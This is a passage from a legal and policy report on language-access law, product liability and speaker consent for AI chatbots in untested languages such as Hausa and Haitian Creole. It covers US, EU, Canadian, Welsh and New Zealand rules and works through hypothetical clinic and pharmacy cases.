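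*Lau* still has some force in schools because a separate 1974 federal law requires them to take appropriate action to overcome students' language barriers, but that law doesn't help patients.

### English as the official language

In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. It also revoked a 2000 order that had directed agencies to improve access for people with limited English (Department of Justice, 2025). The Department of Justice withdrew its guidance to funding recipients in April, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

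The Attorney General's July 2025 memo, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Department of Justice, 2025), encourages federal agencies to consider English-only services where the law allows and to use AI and machine translation to save money. If an agency decides it must offer a service in another language, the memo recommends an accurate translation with a note that the English version is authoritative.

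An agency could use the memo to justify withholding a language or releasing a machine-translated version with a label. The recommended label would help the agency more than the reader. Someone who can't read English would learn from it that the English text takes precedence, but not which parts of the translation might be wrong.

The order does not require private businesses to use English. In *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*, the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, argues that the order and memo apply only to federal agencies and leave the duties of funding recipients unchanged. That is true of the order, but the memo announced that the Department of Justice would stop relying on disparate-impact rules, a change that did affect recipients.

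### Human review of machine translation

The rule is stronger in health care, where Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination, including by national origin, in programmes that receive federal money. Its implementing regulation, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires providers to take reasonable steps to give each person with limited English meaningful access. According to the National Health Law Program (2025), this includes people in the provider's service area who are not existing patients. Language help must be free, accurate and timely.

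A qualified human translator must review a provider's machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights or access, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex or technical language. Advice about a dose would qualify. When HHS proposed the rule, it cited studies that had found error rates too high for actual use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Translation software has improved since then, but the rule requires review regardless of the error rate.

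This rule still applies after two recent legal changes. A federal court struck down the gender-identity parts of the Section 1557 regulations, but HHS (2026) announced in June that the core protections remained in effect. According to LeadingAge, the July 2026 change to disparate impact applies only to Title VI.

It is less clear how the rule applies to a chatbot. A chatbot that translates a patient's question into English and the answer back into her language is using machine translation, and no human can review every reply before she reads it. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, HHS asked for review "as soon as practicable". That timing may work for a leaflet, but a patient could act on a chatbot's advice within minutes.

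If the model writes its answer directly in the patient's language, the provider could argue that there is no text to translate and so no duty to have a human review the answer. The general accuracy requirement for language help would still apply, but the argument could encourage providers to choose direct answers even where translation is safer.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. HHS justified its July change by saying that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and Section 1557 incorporates the ground of national origin from Title VI. A provider accused of failing to give meaningful access might therefore argue that HHS can't require access without proof of intent.

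### California and Colorado

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles people, whatever their "primary language", to full and equal services in all business establishments. California Legislature's *SB 600* (2015) added primary language to the Act. Unlike Title VI, the Act covers private companies that receive no public funding, so it can apply to a developer that sells a chatbot directly to Californians.

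Under the same amendment, however, the Act doesn't require a business to provide services in any language other than English unless another law does (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 51*). A Californian company can therefore offer its chatbot only in English, but it could not refuse to let a Vietnamese speaker use the English version or charge her more for it.

The law is less clear when a company offers a Vietnamese version that is less safe. According to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights at Business Establishments* (2025), businesses may not provide "inferior service" because of a protected characteristic. A company could reply that the Vietnamese version is less safe because there was less training data, and that it did not intend to treat Vietnamese speakers worse. This would help its defense, since courts generally require plaintiffs to show intentional discrimination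 under the Unruh Act. The company may still face the least legal risk if it doesn't offer Vietnamese at all.

Colorado's 2024 AI law went further, but its requirements did not take effect. It defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of "limited proficiency in the English language", and it would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination in high-risk systems. According to the privacy organisation EPIC, the AI company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Department of Justice moved to join the case.

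Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement in May 2026, which applies from 1 January 2027. A lawyer quoted in IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* says the changes included removing the references to algorithmic discrimination.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that materially influences important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Companies must make their notices about this technology reasonably accessible to people with limited English. This mainly helps them read about the technology behind a decision, whereas the 2024 law would have protected them from a worse decision. Colorado's general anti-discrimination laws still apply to the decision.

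Developers must also tell deployers about "known limitations" of covered technology, including circumstances in which deployers should not use it. This requirement favors a label for deployers. However, a developer that finds a problem in Haitian Creole must disclose it, but may have no known limitation to report if it never tests the language.

### Laws that require a language

Quebec's Charter of the French Language gives consumers a right to service in French, including from private businesses. It also requires software to be available in French if a French version exists. A company may offer the software in other languages, but the French version must have technical characteristics that are at least equivalent. It is unclear whether "technical characteristics" include safety, but a company would find it hard to call a French chatbot equivalent if it lacked the English version's filters.

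Wales has similar rules for public bodies. Under the Welsh Language Measure of 2011, councils must follow standards that commonly require their apps to work fully in Welsh and treat Welsh no less favourably than English. A council whose Welsh app is worse than its English one has to improve it, because a warning label would not meet the standard.

Both laws create strong pressure for release, but they protect a language's status more than the safety of people who speak only that language. Almost all adult Welsh speakers can also use the English version, so withholding a dangerous Welsh chatbot would hurt them much less than withholding a Hausa one might hurt a Hausa speaker. Quebec's law gives a Haitian Creole speaker in Montreal no right to service in Creole.

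The woman in Kano cannot rely on any of these laws. Title VI protects people in the United States. The Unruh Act protects people within California's jurisdiction, so it does not cover her even if the developer has its head office in the state. Nigeria's constitution prohibits laws and government actions that discriminate by ethnic group or place of origin, but it does not list language as a protected ground, and a foreign company's launch decision is not a government action.

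### A clinic chatbot without Haitian Creole

Suppose a private clinic in Miami receives federal money and launches a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, medicines and appointments. The chatbot works well in English and Spanish, but the clinic's tests show that it gives unsafe answers more often in Haitian Creole, which many patients speak. The clinic could leave Creole out or launch in all three languages, with Creole less safe than the other two. The table shows how the main laws would probably apply, and what would change if the clinic were elsewhere.

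| Law | Creole left out | Creole offered but weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Title VI | Lawful unless the clinic intends to exclude Haitian patients | Lawful unless it intends to treat them worse |
| Section 1557 rule | Lawful if patients get adequate language help another way | Doubtful, because language help must be accurate |
| Unruh Act (in California) | Lawful | Unclear, because the service is inferior |
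| Colorado's new law (in Colorado) | No duty to add it | No minimum quality |
| Race Equality Directive (in the EU) | May need a justification | May need a justification |

Under Title VI, the clinic's reasons matter most. The Attorney General's memo cites *Moua v. City of Chico* (2004), in which a court rejected a claim by Hmong crime victims after police failed to provide them with interpreters. The court said it might have inferred discrimination if the authorities had singled out one language group. A clinic that chose Spanish because more of its patients speak it has a nondiscriminatory reason. Emails showing that managers left out Creole to discourage Haitian patients would be evidence of intentional discrimination. A court could more easily treat Haitian Creole as a stand-in for national origin than it could limited English in general, because Creole is closely tied to one national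 origin.

The Section 1557 rule depends much less on motive. If the clinic leaves Creole out of the chatbot, it can meet its duty by connecting patients to a qualified interpreter by phone. That may not be enough if the chatbot is the only way to ask an urgent question at night. The clinic also can't expect a patient to bring her bilingual daughter to interpret. The rule allows a child to interpret only temporarily in an emergency, while the clinic finds a qualified interpreter.

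Patients may turn down language help, but the rule has no exception for inaccurate help, so the clinic cannot comply by offering the weaker Creole version with a warning label. As with the Hausa assistant, a better design would let the chatbot give opening hours in Creole and, if it can recognise medical questions, pass them to an interpreter.

Colorado's new law would have little effect on this chatbot. It excludes tools that only provide information, if nobody markets them for important decisions and a use policy forbids using them that way. It also exempts most health-care providers from its main duties, including the duty to make notices accessible to people with limited English. The clinic would still have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, but the law does not specify which language the notice must be in.

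The company that makes the model has few of these duties. Unless it receives federal health funding itself, Section 1557 doesn't apply to it, so it can sell the clinic a model it has never tested in Creole. The clinic can try to require tests in the contract, but a small clinic has little bargaining power. Liability law determines who pays if a patient is injured.

### How offering nothing can satisfy an equality rule

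The clinic can end the difference between its Spanish and Creole chatbots by improving the Creole version or by switching off the chatbot for everyone. Either usually complies with a law that only prohibits treating one group worse than another, which is the legal form of the levelling-down problem.

The US Supreme Court accepted an extreme version of this in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). After a court ruled against segregation in the public facilities of Jackson, Mississippi, the city closed its swimming pools instead of integrating them. The Court held, five to four, that this did not violate equal protection, because the city had closed the pools to Black and white residents alike.

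Something similar happened online after the Department of Justice found in 2016 that many of the free videos published by the University of California, Berkeley, were inaccessible to people with disabilities, partly because they lacked proper captions. The following year, the university removed more than 20,000 recordings from public view, citing the cost of fixing them among its reasons. The public lost access to free lectures, with no benefit to deaf people.

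Language law makes this easier still, because American courts often treat English as the neutral default. In *Soberal-Perez v. Heckler* (1983), which the Attorney General's memo also cites, a federal appeals court let the government provide forms and instructions for disability benefits only in English. An English-only clinic does the least for people with limited English, but it has the simplest defence under Title VI because it can say that it gives everyone the same service. A clinic that adds Spanish has to be ready to explain why it did not add Creole, and one that adds a weak Creole version has to defend its quality.

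Some duties begin only when a business chooses to use a particular language. In California, a business that negotiates certain contracts mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean must give the customer a translation of the contract. This protects customers from agreeing to terms they can't read, but a business can avoid the duty by negotiating only in English.

The Section 1557 rule is harder to satisfy by offering nothing, because it is based on the help a patient needs, not the help other patients get. Even if the clinic switched off the chatbot in every language, a Creole speaker would be entitled to meaningful access to its care. The clinic can therefore lawfully withhold the Creole chatbot, but it may have to pay for the interpreter the chatbot was meant to replace.

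## Who pays when a model fails in an untested language

Suppose an online pharmacy in Hamburg launches a medicine-advice bot in January 2027. The pharmacy builds it on an American developer's model and sells it under its own name. The developer's model card lists 12 supported languages, not including Hausa, and puts all others out of scope. The pharmacy doesn't block Hausa. A mother asks in Hausa how much paracetamol to give her four-year-old son, and the bot tells her to give ten times the right dose. The overdose damages the boy's liver, and he spends three weeks in hospital before he recovers.

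His treatment costs €30,000, which the family's health insurer pays. The family's own loss, for later care and the boy's pain, comes to €26,000. The pharmacy blames the model, and the developer says it never offered the model for use in Hausa.

### What the contracts decide

Developers usually supply models on terms that leave the risk with the business using them. Under the Llama 4 licence, Meta provides the model "as is" and makes the business solely responsible for deciding whether it is suitable. The business must also cover Meta's losses if a third party brings a claim over the business's use of the model. The acceptable-use policy bars businesses from practising medicine without a licence and requires them to tell users about known dangers, but a business that has never tested the model in Hausa may not know of any dangers in that language. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*,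 companies that host the models may add their own terms.

A company in Hamburg couldn't use Llama 4, because the licence excludes EU companies, but other developers use similar liability terms. If the pharmacy accepted those terms, it would struggle to recover anything from the developer, which had promised nothing about Hausa.

However, a contract normally binds only the parties to it, and the boy has not agreed to anything. His mother may have accepted the pharmacy's terms of use, but German law voids standard terms that exclude liability for negligent injury. American courts sometimes reach the same result. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission.

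The contracts therefore mostly determine which company bears the cost after the family has received compensation. An indemnity is also useful only if the company that gave it can pay. If the pharmacy goes bankrupt, the developer may have to pay the boy and recover nothing from the pharmacy.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) requires a company to compensate people injured by its defective product, even if the company was careful. The Directive covers software, including AI systems that people use online. A company that puts its name on a product counts as its manufacturer, so the pharmacy is liable if the bot is defective. The developer is also liable if its model is a defective component that made the bot defective. The boy could then claim the full amount from either company. If the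 developer is outside the EU, he could also claim from whoever imported the model or from the developer's authorised representative.

The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction moved it by a day. The Directive covers the bot because it launches in January. If the model reached the market earlier, its developer could argue that the 1985 directive applies to it instead. Lawyers have long disputed whether software is a product under that directive.

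National parliaments also have to turn the Directive into law. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished, twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken only first steps, and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), but Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. If the pharmacy were in Vienna and Austria missed the deadline, the boy couldn't rely on the Directive directly against a private company. He would have to use Austria's older law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible, or seek compensation from the Austrian state for acting late.

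The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. An asylum seeker in Milan who misses an appeal deadline because of a wrong answer in Farsi would normally have no claim under the Directive either. They would need to bring a different claim, such as negligence. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada negligent and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares.

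### Whether a wrong dose is a defect

The Directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so the pharmacy could argue that a dose is just information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and the Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

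The family seems to have the better argument, though, because the bot's software produces the dose, whereas a newspaper prints advice that a person wrote. According to the preamble, software can cause damage when it runs, and the supply of traffic data to a navigation system is a component of that system. No court has yet ruled on chatbots under the new rules, which don't apply until 9 December.

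A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, and the needs of its intended users. If a pharmacy's chatbot answers in fluent Hausa, most people would expect it not to give advice that could poison a child.

A notice saying "not tested in Hausa" would count as part of the product's presentation, but under the Directive a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes predictable misuse, and people can be expected to write in Hausa to a bot that answers in Hausa. The notice would therefore give the pharmacy much less legal protection than blocking Hausa or passing questions about doses to a pharmacist.

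The test is closer to requiring a minimum level of safety than to requiring equal safety across languages. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the family couldn't win just by showing that the bot's German answers were safer.

The claim against the developer is weaker, because the developer addressed its language list to a business that could read and act on it. The developer also has a defence if the pharmacy's design caused the defect, and the pharmacy chose to leave Hausa switched on. The family could reply that the developer knew its model would answer in Hausa. That reply would be stronger if the developer, like Meta, had published a sample prompt telling the model to respond in the user's language.

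### What the family must prove

The family has to prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them. If the mother kept the conversation, this should be fairly easy. A court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, and a tenfold dosing error would probably count as one. It presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of the defect, and liver damage is typical of a paracetamol overdose.

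If she didn't keep it but has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to make the pharmacy disclose its records. If the pharmacy fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the bot was defective.

A less obvious mistake would be harder to prove. Suppose the bot had misunderstood a Hausa word for a symptom and advised the mother to wait a day. The boy might have become just as ill anyway. When technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this rule. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

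The family's claim can also be easier to prove if the pharmacy broke safety law. A bot that advises individual patients on treatment may count as a medical device, which must meet EU safety requirements before launch. If the pharmacy ignored requirements meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court would presume a defect.

The family could also request the companies' Hausa test results. A court can order a company to organise its existing evidence into a new document, but that doesn't help if nobody ran a test. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, but it isn't enough that the company itself didn't know because it hadn't tested. A Hausa-speaking pharmacist could have found this mistake in an afternoon. Finland's draft law omits this defence, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses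 and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*.

A label could still reduce an adult user's compensation, because a court may cut it when the injured person was also at fault. Under the Directive's wording, the mother's mistake wouldn't reduce her son's claim, because he isn't responsible for her.

### When a deployer takes on a developer's duties

The AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt, and most of them fall on the "provider" of a system. The pharmacy is the provider of its bot from the start, because it built the bot and launched it under its own name. The American company remains the provider of the model.

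A business that buys a finished system can also become its provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital would do the last of these if it used a general chatbot to triage emergency patients. The original provider must then supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A list of supported languages doesn't obviously meet that condition.

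Training a model further in Hausa rarely makes a business the provider of the model under the AI Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and a Hausa project would use a tiny fraction of that.

The Product Liability Directive instead makes a company liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Training a model on Hausa might count as a substantial modification if it changed the model's performance in a way the original developer hadn't foreseen and created a new danger. But modifications that the manufacturer authorises count as within its control. Meta expressly allows businesses to fine-tune Llama for other languages, so a claimant could argue that Meta shares responsibility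 for the result. Meta could reply that a general permission gives it no control over a particular Hausa version.

Volunteers who publish a free, open-source Hausa model outside any commercial activity are exempt. A company that builds their model into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

### American law and English-only warnings

If the pharmacy were in Los Angeles, the family would rely on California law. To prove negligence, they would have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Leaving untested dose advice switched on in Hausa looks careless. The family could also argue that the bot was defectively designed, because a safer design would have passed dose questions to a pharmacist, and that the companies failed to warn of a danger. According to Advocate Magazine's *When that which is supposed to heal, does more harm than good*,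 evidence of the state of the art helps a court decide whether a manufacturer knew or should have known of a risk.

The claims for design defect and failure to warn would be easier to make if the bot counted as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. A chatbot that calculates a dose resembles both the book and the charts in some ways.

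The early chatbot cases settled little of this. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. Also in May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because OpenAI had warned users about mistakes. The person who got the answer could read those warnings and didn't believe the answer, but a warning in English would not help someone who reads only Hausa.

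Courts have also disagreed about whether a warning in English is enough. In 1965 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a pesticide maker after two farm workers from Puerto Rico died, ruling that the jury could find the English label inadequate because it lacked a skull and crossbones or a similar symbol. In 1992 a federal judge in Miami let a jury decide whether linseed oil advertised to Spanish speakers needed a warning in Spanish or in symbols. The jury found for Home Depot, which had sold the oil. According to In Compliance Magazine, Home Depot asked many of its suppliers to add Spanish to their warnings three days before the verdict.

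The leading California case is *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993). Jorge Ramirez developed Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver, after his mother gave him Plough's children's aspirin. Plough had printed a warning in English, but she could read only Spanish. In Compliance Magazine notes that the aspirin was advertised to Spanish speakers. An appeal court sided with the family, but the California Supreme Court ruled for Plough because state and federal law required warnings only in English and the court wanted a uniform rule.

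A developer could cite *Ramirez* to defend an English-only warning, but the case differs in two important ways. Regulators had specified the language of drug labels, whereas no comparable rule specifies English for chatbot warnings. A chatbot can also give advice in the user's language, which a bottle of aspirin cannot do. The majority left open whether a company could be liable for misleading foreign-language advertising when the accurate warning was in English, and Justice Mosk of the California Supreme Court wrote separately to stress that the question remained open. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose in Hausa, with its warning in English, is closer to that kind of advertising than to the aspirin in *Ramirez*.

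The developer has another defence. Under *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a supplier in California can meet its duty to warn users by warning a business buyer, if it actually and reasonably relies on that buyer to pass the warning on. A clear model card would help the developer. But if the developer knows that deployers routinely ignore its language list, its reliance on them looks less reasonable.

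### Would liability drive developers out of small languages?

Some people argue that the developer should bear the loss because it measured the safety gap, earns money from the product, and would otherwise have little reason to fix the problem. Opponents reply that developers would then drop small languages or stop testing them, since a test result can become evidence in court.

An example with invented figures shows when the first objection is right. A Hausa health assistant earns its developer €200,000 and creates €3 million of value in total, before counting injuries. It causes 20 injuries costing €50,000 each, for a total of €1 million. A €300,000 repair would prevent 16 of them, leaving €200,000 of harm. The table shows the developer's profit or loss and the net benefit to society under different rules.

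| | Release unrepaired | Release repaired | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | +€200,000 | −€100,000 | €0 |
| Full liability | −€800,000 | −€300,000 | €0 |
| Full liability, but one victim in ten claims | +€100,000 | −€120,000 | €0 |
| Full liability and a €350,000 repair grant | −€800,000 | +€50,000 | €0 |
| Net benefit to society | €2.0 million | €2.5 million | €0 |

Without liability, the developer does best by releasing the dangerous, unrepaired version. With full liability, it withholds the Hausa version, which is the worst result for society. If the assistant earned more than €500,000, full liability would make repair profitable. The objection is therefore strong for languages whose speakers would benefit a lot but bring in little money, and weak for Spanish or French. It also assumes that most victims claim compensation. If only one in ten does, the developer again does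 best by releasing the unrepaired version.

Liability has driven companies out of a market before. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court recounted how lawsuits in the 1980s led two of the three American makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough to withdraw. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Home Depot responded to its much smaller lawsuit by asking for more Spanish on labels, but adding a second language to a label is cheap, and the company had many Spanish-speaking customers.

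How much a developer can protect itself by not testing depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a developer that measured a danger in Hausa and launched anyway is in a worse legal position than one that never tested, although courts can also ask what the second developer should have known. Under the EU's no-fault rule, skipping tests gives less protection because an untested product is just as defective, though test results can still make a claim easier to prove. Courts could reduce the advantage of not testing by presuming a defect when a company launches a risky function in a language and can't produce any test of it in that language.

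Neither rule makes a company pay for the harm caused by withholding a feature from a language. The pharmacy is liable if its bot gives a Hausa speaker a dangerous answer, but normally not if it blocks Hausa and she stays home with a sick child.

EU lawmakers are debating this question more broadly. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by a company's fault. In October 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported a split over bringing such rules back. One Green member of the European Parliament said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, another member. The charger comparison fits the overdose. It fits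 the decision to offer Hausa less well, because a household without a dangerous charger can easily buy a safe one.

### Other ways to pay for the harm

Insurance can compensate victims when a small deployer can't afford to. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover the new risks from software. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that doesn't know how often a model fails in Hausa may refuse to cover its use in that language or charge a high premium. It could also offer a discount for testing, which would give the pharmacy a reason to test.

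A compensation fund can pay people without a lawsuit against the company. Congress created one for vaccine injuries in 1986, after the vaccine makers withdrew, and a tax on each dose pays for it, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Under the EU's Directive, countries may use such funds when nobody is liable or the liable companies are insolvent, preferably without public money. A levy on all AI sales would spread the cost of injuries in Hausa across users of every language, so developers would have less reason to drop Hausa. But if every developer paid the same rate, none would save money by making its model safer in Hausa, so the levy should be higher for companies with worse safety results.

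Developers could also indemnify deployers for losses in every supported language. "Supported" would then have a financial meaning, and the Hamburg pharmacy would know that the developer wouldn't cover its losses in Hausa. A small local firm that adapts a model to Hausa could go bankrupt if a large customer passed on the cost of one injury. The Directive lets customers agree not to pass such costs on to small software firms. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany and Slovakia left this rule out of their drafts, and that Germany said its contract law already made the rule unnecessary.

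A safe harbour would give developers some legal protection if they published test results for each language. This would address the worry that testing only creates evidence for claimants. American states could offer a safe harbour, but EU countries can't do so for claims under the Directive, because they may not limit a company's liability to injured people. The protection should cover punitive damages, which punish a company beyond the victim's loss, but not compensation. It should also apply only to the kinds of harm tested, so that passing a test about theft and weapons doesn't protect a developer from claims over its model's advice about doses.

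Public funding doesn't compensate victims, but it most directly addresses the problem of small languages. Once someone has written a good set of Hausa medical questions and trained people to grade the answers, every developer can benefit, so no single company has much reason to pay for that work. In the example above, a €350,000 grant for the repair turns the repaired version from a loss into a small profit under full liability. Without liability, the developer would also take the grant, because it would earn €250,000 from the repaired version and only €200,000 from the unrepaired one. But the victims and their insurers would then bear the €200,000 cost of the four remaining injuries.

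### If nobody sues

In the Hamburg case, both the family and the insurer can reclaim their costs. The insurer can do so because the Directive also allows claims by someone who has taken over the injured person's rights.

| | Insurer bears | Family bears | Pharmacy bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody claims | €30,000 | €26,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Claims against the pharmacy succeed | €0 | €0 | €56,000 | €0 |
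| Claims against the developer succeed and the pharmacy honours its indemnity | €0 | €0 | €56,000 | €0 |
| Claims against the developer succeed but the pharmacy is bankrupt | €0 | €0 | €0 | €56,000 |

The first outcome is probably the most common. The Harvard Medical Practice Study found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals in 1984 filed a malpractice claim. A Hausa speaker in Hamburg may also not realise that the bot was wrong, may have deleted the conversation, and may not find a lawyer she can talk to. The insurer has lawyers, but it will claim only if someone tells it that a chatbot was involved.

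The woman in Kano would have even less help. Nigeria's 2018 consumer protection law makes suppliers liable for damage from defective goods and services, but a judgment against a developer with no assets in Nigeria would be hard to enforce. Most Nigerians also have no health insurance, so her family would have to pay the hospital bill themselves or go without treatment.

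## What speakers of affected languages say they want

Speakers could have a say while a developer is still deciding whether to launch in their language, whereas compensation comes, if at all, after someone has been hurt. Researchers, journalists and advocates have collected some speakers' views, mostly from small groups and mostly about which tools would be useful or who should own the data. They have rarely asked how much risk speakers would accept in exchange for a service.

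### Which tools people would find useful

For *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages online. Of the respondents, 71% liked the idea of a voice assistant that understands dialect and 20% did not, but only 48% saw a use for one that answers in dialect. For text chatbots, the figures were 52% for understanding dialect and 34% for replying in it. Spellcheckers met opposition from 59%, some of whom write the way people talk in their own area and don't want software to correct them towards an arbitrary standard.

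When developers list the languages they support, they usually don't distinguish between understanding a language and answering in it, but these speakers often would. An assistant could take a question in Bavarian and answer in Standard German, which most dialect speakers know and developers test far more. Answering Hausa questions in English, however, would be little help to a speaker who reads no English.

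The respondents were volunteers who heard about the survey from friends, social media or dialect societies, and about a third were active in preserving their dialect. These activists liked most of the tools better than other respondents did, but excluding them barely changed the ranking. The answer scale is a bigger problem for launch decisions. It ran from "not useful" to "useful", so someone who thought a tool was dangerous would have given the same answer as someone who found it pointless. The researchers suggest that future surveys use a scale from harmful to useful.

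They also summarise surveys of other small languages, with different results. More speakers of Karelian, Breton, Basque and Sardinian wanted spellcheckers than didn't. In a survey of 37 creole speakers, those who were also highly proficient in the local prestige language were less interested in tools for their creole. That makes sense if a feature matters most to people who can't use it in another language.

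Steven Bird, a linguist who has worked with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, questions whether outsiders should begin with a list of tools. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), he argued that technologists treat Indigenous languages as data they are free to take, which undermines the local people with authority over that knowledge. In a 2022 paper, he added that local languages often serve different purposes from the languages people use with outsiders, so a community may not need its language to do everything English does. On this view, leaving a language out of a chatbot isn't automatically a loss to its speakers. The argument is stronger for a language with a few hundred speakers, who use another language at the clinic, than for Hausa, which millions of people use for trade and news.

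### Māori views on data and consent

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster owned by five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, wants technology in its language and control over that technology. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of recordings, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so Te Hiku and a local technology company built a tool to do it. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) puts Te Hiku's transcription accuracy at 92%.

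In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours in Māori (Chandran, 2023, *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*). Four members of Te Hiku's language technology project responded with an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They mainly asked where companies got Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to build on it and release the result (quoted in Willison, 2023, a blog post of the same title). Their objection would stand even if Whisper never made a mistake in Māori, so a higher safety score would not resolve it.

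Making the data free for everyone doesn't satisfy Te Hiku either. In his conference slides *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona (2022) compared putting language data into Common Voice, a public collection of recordings, to putting Indigenous artefacts into museums in the 18th century. He worries, among other things, that privileged groups may benefit more from open goods. At a summit in November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig predicted that technology companies would take the value of Māori data offshore and then sell Māori knowledge back to Māori (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

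Te Hiku tries to keep control through licences. Kukutai (2024) describes the "stewardship licenses" Te Hiku wrote for its apps and the software interface behind them. RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, has published conditions for an agreement involving Te Hiku. These bar reuse of the material beyond what the parties agreed and provide for a review of how well the tools handle dialect and transcribe names no longer in use. A community body could similarly write a safety test into a contract. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and OpenAI didn't need Te Hiku's signature to collect Māori audio from the web. B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet* cites a 2024 report that New Zealand law cannot protect Te Hiku's database.

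Some people don't want such products at all, whoever makes them. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru describes voice recognition and automatic translation of Māori as colonisation, "no matter if by Māori or by tauiwi" (non-Māori), and says that traditional stories warn against recording the voice. This objection would also apply to Te Hiku's own transcription tool. But Taiuru doesn't seem to reject all AI. B2B News reports that in March 2026 he published a framework to help Māori organisations evaluate AI systems.

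### Signing avatars in New Zealand

About 25,000 people use New Zealand Sign Language, one of the country's official languages. A local company, Kara Technologies, is building animated avatars that sign. According to 1News' *Sign language AI avatars to include Māori concepts, signs* (2025), Māori Deaf people celebrated the inclusion of Māori signs. The avatars are meant for emergencies and for places that lack interpreters, such as public transport, according to 1News' *AI avatars to deliver real-time NZ sign language translations* (2026).

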